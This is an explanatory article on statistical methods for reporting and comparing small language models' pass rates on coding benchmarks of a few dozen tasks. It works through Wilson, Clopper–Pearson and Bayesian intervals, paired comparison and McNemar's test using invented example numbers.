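# Reporting and comparing small language models' scores on a few dozen coding tasks: confidence intervals, Wilson intervals and significance tests

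## Pass rates on a few dozen functions, and what is uncertain about them

A small language model has roughly ten billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer. Models of that size run on a single graphics card, sometimes on a laptop, and many of them write computer code. In *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025) ran 20 of them, with 0.4 to 10 billion parameters, on cards with 24 GB of memory.

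To compare small language models, researchers give each one the same programming tasks and report its pass rate, the share of tasks it solves, often with a readability score for its code. The pass rate depends partly on chance, because another set of equally hard tasks would have given a somewhat different number. With only a few dozen tasks, the difference can be large. Statisticians have two standard tools for dealing with this. A confidence interval gives a range around an estimate, and a significance test checks how easily chance alone could produce a difference as large as the one observed. Both need some care when there are so few tasks.

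### From prompt to pass rate

The usual procedure took its present form with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The model receives a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, and then writes the body of the function. One docstring asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and gives the example that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should yield 12.

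Next, a program runs the finished function against the unit tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no harm. Each unit test calls the function on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. The function passes only if it gets every test right, so a single wrong answer or crash makes it fail. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, apply the same rule with six hidden tests per problem, so a program that gets five right counts the same as one that gets none.

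Researchers run the code rather than compare its text with a reference solution, because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Below, "function" means one coding task together with its unit tests, and "generation" means one answer a model produces for one function. With one generation per function, the pass rate is the fraction of functions in the set that the model passes. Papers often write this as pass@1.

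Inadequate tests can make a pass or fail verdict wrong. Too few tests can let an incorrect program pass, and HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average, while *CodeEval* (2026), a more recent Python set, has 2.4. Bad tests can also fail a correct program. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of quantum-programming tasks on which the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra at first scored 0% in one topic, because the tests checked quantities that the prompts hadn't specified. Once the researchers removed those checks, the same outputs scored 94.1%. Confidence intervals don't account for these errors, because the calculation assumes every verdict is correct.

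### Why the sets are small

These benchmarks are small mainly because the tasks take a lot of work to write. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because models train on a large fraction of the public code on GitHub, which already contains solutions to many existing programming exercises. Tasks in specialised fields take much more work. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write code for the finite element method, which engineers use to compute how structures deform under load. Each of its 33 tasks needs a correct reference solution, a detailed docstring with the mathematical requirements, a group of unit tests, and some deliberately wrong solutions that the tests should reject. The team chose depth over number. The follow-up, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), has only 17 tasks, which are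 harder.

Quantum programming benchmarks are similarly small. *QuanBench+* (2026) has 42 tasks. Seefried and colleagues evaluated models on older sets of 44 and 67 tasks, among others, and their own new set has 96, with 15 to 17 on each of six topics. Outside these fields, the code portion of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), which tests changes to existing software projects, has 80 tasks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) see a general trend of evaluators turning to specialised benchmarks as models master the big, easy ones. The specialised benchmarks have expensive, high-quality labels and often hold tens to hundreds of examples.

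Hardware matters too, especially for small models, because people often test them on the machines they would use them on. Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, ran four models on a laptop graphics card with 12 GB of memory and asked them to repair faulty programs. To keep the prompts manageable, they took only bugs with a fix of one to three lines from one of their two sources. They still had to drop ten of the 100 bugs selected from that source because the machine could not process the prompts reliably. Their other source was QuixBugs, a collection of 40 short programs with one faulty line each. *How Small is Enough?* (2025) uses the same 40 programs to test compressed small models.

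Large benchmarks also give small samples when their results are split by category or language. *CodeEval* has 602 problems, but they fall into 24 categories of 20 to 48 problems each, and a claim about how well a model handles one category rests on those few. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) reports scores by programming language, with only 23 tasks for Elixir and 13 for Clojure.

### These functions, or functions like these

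Suppose a model passes 21 of 30 functions. The 70% pass rate describes one run, but readers usually take it to mean more. They might read it as how well the model does on these 30 functions over many runs, or how well it does on a wider class of tasks of which the 30 are examples, such as short Python functions that process lists and text.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these two quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, NIST's web notice announcing the document, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The best single estimate is about the same for both, but generalized accuracy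 is more uncertain because only some of the possible questions were tried. Its intervals are therefore wider, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

Most readers are interested in generalized accuracy, because they will use the model on functions other than the 30 in the test. To estimate it, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions.

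Nobody actually draws coding tasks at random from all coding tasks. People write the ones they think of, or keep the ones that suit their purpose. In *QuanBench+*, 31 of the 42 tasks concern quantum algorithms, so its pass rate applies to tasks with roughly that mix. The selection can even depend on the models. *Longtail-SWE* mostly leaves out tasks that one particular model, Qwen 3.8 27B, solved in all three of its trial attempts, which may bias that model's score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists independence between test items and models among the conditions for inferring performance on new cases. The statistics can show how much chance in the selection of tasks affects a score if the tasks were drawn at random. Whether the 30 functions resemble the tasks somebody cares about is a matter of judgement.

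### The binomial model

The simplest description of a pass rate treats each function as the toss of a weighted coin. The model passes with some probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. If there are n functions, the probability of exactly k passes is

P(k passes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n functions pass. This is the binomial model. Take a model whose true pass probability is 0.70 and give it 30 functions. It passes exactly 21 of them, the "right" number, only 16% of the time. It lands somewhere between 18 and 24 passes, a pass rate of 60% to 80%, about 84% of the time, and in the remaining cases it lands further out still.

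The binomial model assumes that the functions are independent, so that passing one does not change the chance of passing another, and that every function has the same probability of being passed.

In practice, the tasks in a set are often not independent. Of the 17 tasks that Hamdi and colleagues use, ten are variants of four computations, and the variants differ in how many ready-made helper functions the prompt supplies. A model that misunderstands the underlying mechanics will tend to fail all the variants. In the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, the models work through 80 problems in one long session and can reuse helper code from earlier problems, so solving one problem can help them solve others. When results are correlated like this, the set provides less information than its size suggests. Three tasks that always pass or fail together provide only as much information as one,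 and a calculation that counts them as three understates the uncertainty.

The assumption that every task has the same pass probability looks even less realistic. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single model had pass probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Among the finite element tasks, 14 of 15 models solved one task in all five attempts, while all the models together solved another in four of 75 attempts.

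This second failure does little harm if the target is generalized accuracy. Suppose a function is drawn at random from the wider class and the language model tries it once. Before the draw, nobody knows whether the function will be easy or hard, so the chance of a pass is the average over the class. That average is the same for every draw, so the binomial model holds exactly if the draws are independent. It does not hold if the target is benchmark accuracy, where the set of functions is fixed. For a set of 30 functions, ten at each of the three probabilities above, the average is 0.358, and the binomial model implies that the pass rate typically varies by about 8.8 percentage points from run to run. It actually varies by about 5.1 points, because the easy functions nearly always pass and the hardest nearly always fail. NIST reports the same pattern on real benchmark data, where the simple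 calculation gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

### Four terms

The **standard error** is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value across repeated studies. Under the binomial model it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass probability and n is the number of functions. If p is 0.70, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points with 30 functions. Halving it to 4.2 points takes four times as many functions, or 120. Since the true p is unknown, evaluators generally use the observed pass rate instead.

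A **confidence interval** is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. On the 44-task quantum set, Seefried and colleagues recorded a pass rate of 31.4% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a 95% interval from 22.7% to 40.0%. They want to recheck the scores on that set because of faults in its test program. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread the 95% as the probability that any one interval contains the true value.

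**Coverage** is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. A rule for computing 95% intervals may have coverage below 95%. If its intervals contain the true value in only 900 of 1,000 simulated studies, its coverage is 90%.

The **p-value** measures how surprising the data would be if some hypothesis were true. *The ASA Statement on p values*, which the American Statistical Association adopted in 2016, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model passes half of all functions, and it passes 20 of 30. Under a binomial model with a pass probability of 0.5, the p-value is 0.099, the probability of a count at least 5 away from 15 in either direction.

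### An example with two models

The numbers in this example are invented. Two small language models, one smaller and one larger, each write one answer to the same 30 functions. The smaller model passes 18 of them (60%) and the larger passes 23 (77%). Because both models faced the same functions, the results also show where they agree and where they part:

| | Larger model passes | Larger model fails | Total |
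|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller model passes** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **Smaller model fails** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 23 | 7 | 30 |

Both models pass the same 16 functions and fail the same five. Of the other nine, the larger model alone passes seven and the smaller model alone passes two. These nine account for the whole gap between the models, which is five functions, or about 17 percentage points.

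A paper that reports only the pass rates, 60% and 77%, doesn't show how many functions the two models disagree on. Totals of 18 and 23 are compatible with as few as five disagreements, if the larger model passes everything the smaller one does, and with as many as 19, if the models have as few passes in common as the totals allow.

A reader with the full table still has to decide whether it shows that the larger model is better at tasks of this kind and, if so, by how much.

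## Confidence intervals for one model's pass rate

The smaller model in the example passed 18 of its 30 functions and the larger one passed 23. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) wrote that a single estimate "is of little use unless associated with a measure of its reliability". For a pass rate, that measure is usually a 95% confidence interval, which can be calculated with several formulas. The formulas below all use the binomial model and estimate generalized accuracy, the pass rate over the wider class of functions. They mostly agree to within a few percentage points for 18 or 23 passes, but they differ more for a perfect score, where the most popular formula gives a meaningless interval.

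### The Wald interval

As before, p is the true pass rate and n the number of functions; p̂ is the observed pass rate. If n is large enough, p̂ follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution around p, with standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). A normal quantity lands within 1.96 standard errors of its centre 95% of the time, so in about 95% of studies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This would give a range for p at once if p didn't also appear under the square root. The Wald interval, which is the one in most introductory textbooks, gets round the problem by putting the observed rate there instead:

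p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For the smaller model, the estimated standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/30) = 0.0894. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.175, so the interval runs from 42.5% to 77.5%. For the larger model, the standard error is √(0.767 × 0.233/30) = 0.0772, and the interval runs from 61.5% to 91.8%.

The normal-approximation interval is too narrow when a model passes all 30 functions. Because 1 − p̂ is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The same thing happens at 0%. Thirty passes in a row are good evidence that a model rarely fails on such functions, but they can't show that it never does.

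When a score is close to 0% or 100%, the interval can also include impossible pass rates. A model that passes 29 of 30 functions gets an interval from 90.2% to 103.1%. According to Bowyer and colleagues, this happens when the share of passes or of failures is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²), where n is the number of functions. With 30 functions the threshold is 11.4%, so it happens whenever a model passes or fails one, two or three of them. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and impossible bounds in a real evaluation of language models on 20 questions about using software tools.

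Cutting the Wald interval off at 100% doesn't improve its coverage. A model with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 30 functions 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ = 0.215), and every time it does, the interval is the single point 100% and misses the true value. The interval also misses in the rare cases where the model passes too few functions, so its coverage is 78% instead of the nominal 95%.

Coverage is also erratic in the middle of the range, because passes come in whole numbers. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the Wald interval contains it whenever the model passes between 10 and 20 functions, which has a probability of 95.7%. However, the interval for 10 passes ends at 50.2%. If the true rate is 50.3%, that interval misses it, and coverage drops to 93.1%.

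Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated many such jumps exactly. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 91.3% with 28 trials, 95.7% with 30 and 91.9% with 40, so adding functions can lower coverage. Even with 100 trials, coverage falls from 95.2% to 91.1% as the true rate goes from 10.6% to 10.7%. The case of 40 trials at 50% falls short of 95% even though the expected numbers of successes and failures are both 20, while textbooks often say that the formula is safe if both are at least 5, or at least 10.

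Averaged over all true pass rates from 0% to 100%, the Wald interval's coverage is 87.5% with 30 trials and 92.2% with 100 (Agresti and Coull, 1998, *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*).

### The Wilson interval

The Wald interval goes wrong by substituting the observed pass rate for the true pass rate, p, in the standard error. *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) avoids this by leaving p under the square root and solving for the values of p that bound the interval.

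The Wilson interval is the set of all possible true rates that a score test does not reject. For a candidate rate p, the test computes the standard error from p itself and rejects p if the observed rate is more than 1.96 of those standard errors away.

To find the ends of that set, write z for 1.96 and square both sides of the inequality above:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n.

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives

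(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0.

The left side is a parabola in p that opens upwards, so it is negative between its two roots, and those roots are the ends of the interval. The quadratic formula puts them at

[2p̂ + z²/n ± √((2p̂ + z²/n)² − 4(1 + z²/n)p̂²)] / [2(1 + z²/n)].

Under the square root, the two terms in 4p̂² cancel and leave (4z²/n) × (p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)). Dividing top and bottom by 2 then gives the usual closed form:

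[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With 30 functions, z² is 3.841 and z²/n is 0.128. For the smaller model the calculation goes as follows:

- The centre is (0.6 + 0.064)/1.128 = 0.589.
- The square root is √(0.00800 + 0.00107) = 0.0952.
- The half-width is 1.96 × 0.0952/1.128 = 0.165.
- The interval runs from 42.3% to 75.4%.

Both limits can be checked against the test. If the true rate were 42.3%, the standard error would be √(0.423 × 0.577/30), or 9.0 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors would be 17.7 points, the distance up to the observed 60%. If the true rate were 75.4%, the standard error would be 7.9 points, and 1.96 standard errors would be 15.4 points, the distance down to 60%.

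For the larger model, the centre is (0.767 + 0.064)/1.128 = 0.736 and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.00596 + 0.00107)/1.128 = 0.146, so the interval runs from 59.1% to 88.2%. It overlaps considerably with the smaller model's interval, but overlap is a poor way to compare two models tested on the same functions.

A perfect score is no longer a problem. With p̂ = 1, the numerator is 1.064 ± 0.064, so the interval runs from 1/1.128, or 88.6%, to exactly 100%. In general, the lower end for a perfect score is n/(n + z²). By symmetry, the interval for a model that fails every task runs from 0% to 11.4%.

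The Wilson interval does not have the observed rate at its centre. Its centre is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half,

p̂ × n/(n + z²) + ½ × z²/(n + z²),

and with 30 functions the observed rate has 88.6% of the weight. The result is the same as adding 1.92 imaginary passes and 1.92 imaginary failures to the data. Nobody puts in the pull towards one half as an assumption that models are mediocre. It comes from the standard error, which is largest at p = 0.5. A candidate rate on the side nearer one half implies more scatter, so it can lie further from the observed rate before the test rejects it. For the larger model, the interval stretches 17.6 points below the observed 76.7% and only 11.5 points above it.

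The Wald interval contains the true pass rate too rarely because it is centred in the wrong place, not because it is too short. Agresti and Coull show that the Wilson interval is narrower whenever the observed rate is between 15% and 85%. For 18 passes in 30 tasks, the Wilson interval is 33.1 percentage points wide and the Wald interval is 35.1.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly, whereas the Wilson interval relies on the normal approximation. For 18 passes out of 30, the lower end is the true pass rate at which the probability of 18 or more passes is exactly 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of 18 or fewer is 2.5%. A computer can find both ends by search or from the beta distribution. The interval is 40.6% to 77.3% for 18 passes and 57.7% to 90.1% for 23.

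If a model passes all 30 tasks, the lower end of the interval is the pass rate p at which the probability of passing all 30, p³⁰, equals 0.025. This gives 88.4%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is built to miss the true rate on each side at most 2.5% of the time, whatever that rate is, so its coverage is never below 95% if the binomial model holds. This guarantee is why people often call it "exact". Its actual coverage is usually higher than 95%, because the number of passes must be a whole number and the probability in each tail therefore seldom equals exactly 2.5%. For the model with a true rate of 95%, coverage is 98.4% for the Clopper–Pearson interval, 93.9% for the Wilson interval and 78% for the Wald interval.

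The extra coverage comes from extra width. At 18 of 30, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 36.7 points wide, about a tenth more than Wilson's.

### Adding two passes and two failures

The Wilson interval is centred on the pass rate the model would have with about two extra passes and two extra failures, so Agresti and Coull suggested adding them and then using the Wald formula. This gives the smaller model 20 passes out of 34, an adjusted rate of 58.8%. The standard error is √(0.588 × 0.412/34) = 0.0844, and the interval runs from 42.3% to 75.4%, the same as Wilson's to one decimal place.

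Agresti and Coull quote Wilson as remarking in 1927 that people who allow two standard errors either way would in effect use the number of successes plus 2, divided by n + 4. They meant the method for elementary courses, where students may balk at the Wilson formula, and they prefer the Wilson interval in statistical practice. The simpler method keeps one fault of the Wald interval, which is that it can extend past 100%. For 30 passes in 30 tasks, it runs from 86.2% to 102.0% and has to be cut off at 100%.

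### Intervals from a Bayesian calculation

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing beliefs about the true pass rate p before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the distribution describing beliefs after seeing them. The convenient prior for a pass rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). The probability of x passes out of n is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

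The 95% credible interval is the middle 95% of that posterior. Unlike a confidence interval, it can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but that probability depends on the prior.

Two priors are common. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For the smaller model, it gives a Beta(19, 13) posterior and an interval from 42.2% to 75.5%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts somewhat more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives an interval from 42.2% to 76.0%.

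The Jeffreys interval can also be justified without a prior belief about the pass rate. The lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is a quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper end is a quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). The Jeffreys interval takes both ends from Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), whose parameters are halfway between those of the other two. Brown and colleagues point out that it therefore always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval and corrects some of its excess width.

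The table below compares the methods on the example. All figures are 95% intervals in percent, and the last column assumes a perfect score.

| Method | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 42.5 to 77.5 | 61.5 to 91.8 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 42.3 to 75.4 | 59.1 to 88.2 | 88.6 to 100 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 40.6 to 77.3 | 57.7 to 90.1 | 88.4 to 100 |
| Agresti–Coull (two passes and two failures added) | 42.3 to 75.4 | 58.7 to 88.4 | 86.2 to 100 (cut off) |
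| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 42.2 to 75.5 | 58.9 to 88.1 | 88.8 to 99.9 |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 42.2 to 76.0 | 59.6 to 88.9 | 92.0 to 100 |

In the first two columns, Wilson, Agresti–Coull and the two Bayesian methods agree to within about a point, so the choice between them hardly matters. The Jeffreys lower bound for a perfect score, 92.0%, differs more from the others. A model with a true rate of 91.9% would pass all 30 functions about 8% of the time, and each time the interval would exclude the true rate. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest a modified version, which replaces the 92.0% with Clopper–Pearson's 88.4%.

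### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Clopper and Pearson wanted limits that would be correct in a specified percentage of repeated samples. Because counts are whole numbers, no ordinary interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every true pass rate. Its coverage is either at least 95% everywhere and usually higher, or above 95% at some rates and below it at others. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95%, and statisticians have argued for decades about whether that guarantee is worth the extra width.

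Agresti and Coull argued for accepting the second. They thought most people who use a 95% interval expect it to be right about 95% of the time across all the problems they use it on, rather than at least 95% of the time even at the worst possible true rate. By that standard the approximate method is clearly better. With 30 trials, average coverage is 95.2% for Wilson and 97.3% for Clopper–Pearson. Wilson's coverage is between 93% and 97% for 88% of true rates, compared with 40% for Clopper–Pearson.

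They also point out that the Wilson interval's coverage drops badly in two narrow bands of true pass rates, one near 0% and one near 100%. More data moves these bands closer to the ends but doesn't remove the drop. With 30 functions, coverage falls to about 84% for a model whose true pass rate is just above 99.4%. Coverage is below 90% for only 0.6% of possible rates, but very strong models tested on easy functions may have rates in that range.

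Brown and colleagues agreed, calling the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommending Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 trials or fewer. The statisticians whose comments were printed with the paper also wanted to drop the Wald interval, but they disagreed about what should replace it. George Casella objected to any interval whose coverage falls below its stated level, writing "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta likewise argued that coverage above the stated level is better than coverage below it.

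Corcoran and Mehta also argued that guaranteeing at least 95% coverage doesn't require intervals as long as Clopper–Pearson's. More elaborate exact methods, which a computer can run in seconds, give shorter intervals with the same guarantee. With 25 trials, they found that the Jeffreys interval was at most 2.5 percentage points shorter than these, and said the difference was negligible most of the time. Brown and colleagues replied that the same graphs showed these exact intervals to be up to 8% or 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals, which they did not consider negligible.

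Much of this is a matter of taste, but Brown and colleagues also argued in their reply that most statistical models are only roughly true, so the coverage calculated from them is only roughly right. They granted that the binomial model holds very precisely in some practical settings. A set of 30 hand-picked coding tasks, some of them perhaps variants of each other, is not one of those settings. The guarantee of at least 95% coverage under the binomial model therefore doesn't apply to the benchmark, and it doesn't seem worth making the interval a tenth wider to get it.

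The Wilson interval is therefore a sensible default for a pass rate on a few dozen functions. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend it, along with the Bayesian interval, after simulating evaluations of this size. Clopper–Pearson remains a reasonable choice when coverage below 95% would be worse than a wider interval, for instance when a contract requires a minimum pass rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) found that practitioners still widely used exact intervals such as Clopper–Pearson, long after methodologists had begun calling them too conservative.

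### How wide the interval is, and how to compute it

The next table gives the full width of the 95% Wilson interval, in percentage points, for different numbers of functions and observed pass rates. The row for 164 functions, the size of HumanEval, uses 115 and 148 passes, because no whole number of passes gives exactly 70% or 90%.

| Functions | 50% passed | 70% passed | 90% passed | All passed |
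|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.1 | 37.3 | 27.3 | 16.1 |
| 30 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 22.2 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 17.0 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| 164 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 0.8 |

A pass rate of 70% on 30 functions has a confidence interval about 31 points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 320 functions. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of functions, so going from 20 to 50 functions narrows the interval by about 13 points, while going from 100 to 164 narrows it by only about 4.

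SciPy, a free Python library for scientific computing, calculates most of these intervals:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

result = binomtest(k=18, n=30)
result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")  # 0.423 to 0.754
result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")   # 0.406 to 0.773
beta(18 + 1, 12 + 1).interval(0.95)                           # 0.422 to 0.755
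```

The "exact" method is Clopper–Pearson, which is SciPy's default. The last line is the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior; replacing both 1s with 0.5 gives the Jeffreys version. Naming the arguments, as here, is safer because the example code in Bowyer and colleagues' paper puts the method before the confidence level, the reverse of SciPy's order.

### What the interval leaves out

All these formulas need only two numbers, the passes and the total. They can't take account of anything that those numbers don't reflect.

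*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) is a benchmark of formatting errors in documents that language models write. Under some conditions a model made an error on all 180 prompts, and the paper reports a failure rate of 100% with a Wilson interval from 97.9% to 100%. The lower end is 180/(180 + 3.84). Lee and Kang describe their intervals as binomial uncertainty over prompt instances, which means the intervals reflect only chance variation in which prompts were included. The 180 prompts share one template, filled in with 15 tasks for each of 12 programming languages and data formats, so the result might not carry over to requests worded differently.

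Of these omissions, related tasks are the easiest to correct for. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, from Statistics Canada's survey journal, solves the same equation as before but replaces n with an effective sample size. This is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative, and the difficult part is estimating it. If the 30 functions in the example overlapped so much that they were only as informative as 20 independent ones, the smaller model's interval would widen from 42.3–75.4% to 38.7–78.1%.

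Flawed tests are harder to allow for. If two of the smaller model's 18 passes came from tests too weak to catch a bug, it solved only 16 functions. The correct interval would then run from 36.1% to 69.8%, but a reader couldn't detect the error from the original count of 18.

Leaked tasks, those that were in the model's training data, cause a similar problem, and a larger benchmark doesn't fix it. Suppose a fifth of the functions leaked, and the model passes all of those from memory and half of the rest, for a score of 60%. With 30 functions, the Wilson interval is 42.3% to 75.4%, which contains 50%, the model's pass rate on functions it hasn't seen. With 600 functions and the same share of leaks, the interval is 56.0% to 63.8%, which excludes 50%.

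The same problem arises when the functions are unrepresentative. If the 30 functions are mostly list processing and a team wants a model for database code, a larger set of list-processing functions will give a more precise estimate of the pass rate on list processing but won't measure how well the model writes database code.

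## Comparing two models on the same functions

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is not a reliable way to test whether the models differ. Here the Wilson intervals, 42.3% to 75.4% for the smaller model and 59.1% to 88.2% for the larger, overlap by about 16 points, and many readers would conclude from this that the data can't distinguish the models. The methods below don't find clear evidence of a difference either, but with slightly different data the overlap check gives the wrong answer.

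### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

Suppose the larger model had passed every function the smaller one did plus seven more, for 25 in all. Its Wilson interval would run from 66.4% to 92.7%, which still overlaps the smaller model's by 9 points. But the larger model would have passed all seven functions on which the two differed. If the models were equally good, one or the other would pass all seven only 1.6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁷).

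The mistake is common enough to appear in a list of false interpretations in *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that a test will give a p-value below 5% if two 95% intervals don't overlap, but can also do so if they overlap.

The algebra shows why. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of the two pass rates. Two intervals of the form "estimate ± 1.96 standard errors" stop overlapping when the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂). A test of the difference compares the gap with 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, which is

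√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. This equals s₁ + s₂ only if r is −1, which would mean that each model passes exactly the functions the other fails. Anyone who waits for the intervals to separate is in effect assuming that. For models with equal standard errors and uncorrelated results, the intervals separate only when the p-value is down to about 0.006.

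For independent samples, using narrower intervals can make checking for overlap more accurate. In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, overlap of 84% intervals came closest to a test at the 5% level. This fits the formula, because 1.96/√2 is 1.39 and an interval of ±1.39 standard errors has about 83% coverage. But the results of two models tested on the same functions are not independent. If their correlation were 0.5, the right confidence level would be about 67%, and readers can't tell the correlation from the two intervals alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists reading overlapping error bars by eye as a common practice that "does not answer the question".

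### How pairing shrinks the uncertainty

If the 30 functions happen to be hard, both models score lower than they would on a typical set, but much of this error cancels in the difference between their scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by using both models' results on each function.

For each function, let L be 1 if the larger model passes and 0 if it fails, and let S be the same for the smaller model. The average of L − S over the 30 functions is the difference in pass rates, and its variance is

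Var(L − S)/n = [Var(L) + Var(S) − 2 Cov(L, S)]/n.

The covariance is the share of functions both models pass minus the product of their pass rates. In the example it is 16/30 − (18/30 × 23/30) = 0.073, a correlation of 0.35. The two variances are 0.179 and 0.240, and subtracting twice the covariance reduces their sum from 0.419 to 0.272. Dividing each sum by 30 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 11.8 points for the unpaired comparison and 9.5 for the paired one. An unpaired comparison would need a separate set of about 46 functions for each model to reach 9.5 points.

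The nine discordant functions, which one model passes and the other fails, give the same figure. L − S is zero on the others, so its variance is 9/30 − (5/30)² = 0.272. The standard error of the difference is smaller when the models disagree on fewer functions.

As Miller points out, luck on individual tries is independent between the models, so it doesn't cancel. Pairing helps only to the extent that both models find the same functions easy and the same ones hard. (Miller illustrates the gain with a correlation of 0.5 and reports a variance one third lower. With the numbers he uses, his formula actually gives a variance one half lower.)

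Pairing substantially reduces the variance when comparing real models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this reduction on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and settings. On most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. Without pairing it would be about twice that, so typical pairs of models have a correlation of around 0.5. For a model that passes half of HumanEval's 164 functions, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach p < 0.05, and a paired one needs 8. On 30 functions, the same arithmetic gives 25 points and 18.

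Pairing does not always reduce the standard error. As Bowyer and colleagues note, a negative correlation between the two models' scores would make the paired difference more variable, as might happen if one model were trained mainly on numerical code and the other on text processing. The paired standard error would then be larger than the unpaired one, but it would still be the correct one to use.

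### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the discordant functions split evenly between the two models. It ignores the 16 functions that both models pass and the five that both fail, because these don't show which model is better. If the two models have the same true pass rate, each discordant function is equally likely to favour either one. The nine discordant functions then behave like nine tosses of a fair coin, and the test calculates how often nine tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 2.

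There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences of nine tosses. In 1 of them the smaller model wins no tosses, in 9 it wins one, and in 36 it wins two. That makes 46 sequences, a probability of 46/512 = 0.090. The two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.180, because it also counts the sequences in which the larger model wins two or fewer. Two equally good models with nine disagreements would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

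This is the exact version of the test. A normal approximation divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, which here gives 5/3 = 1.67 and a p-value of 0.096. Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference first, as a "continuity correction", which raises the p-value to 0.182, close to the exact one.

The exact p-value adds the probabilities of all results at least as uneven as the observed one. The **mid-p** version does the same but counts the observed result at half weight. The probability of the smaller model winning exactly two is 36/512 = 0.070, so the one-sided value falls by 0.035 and the two-sided value by 0.070, from 0.180 to 0.109.

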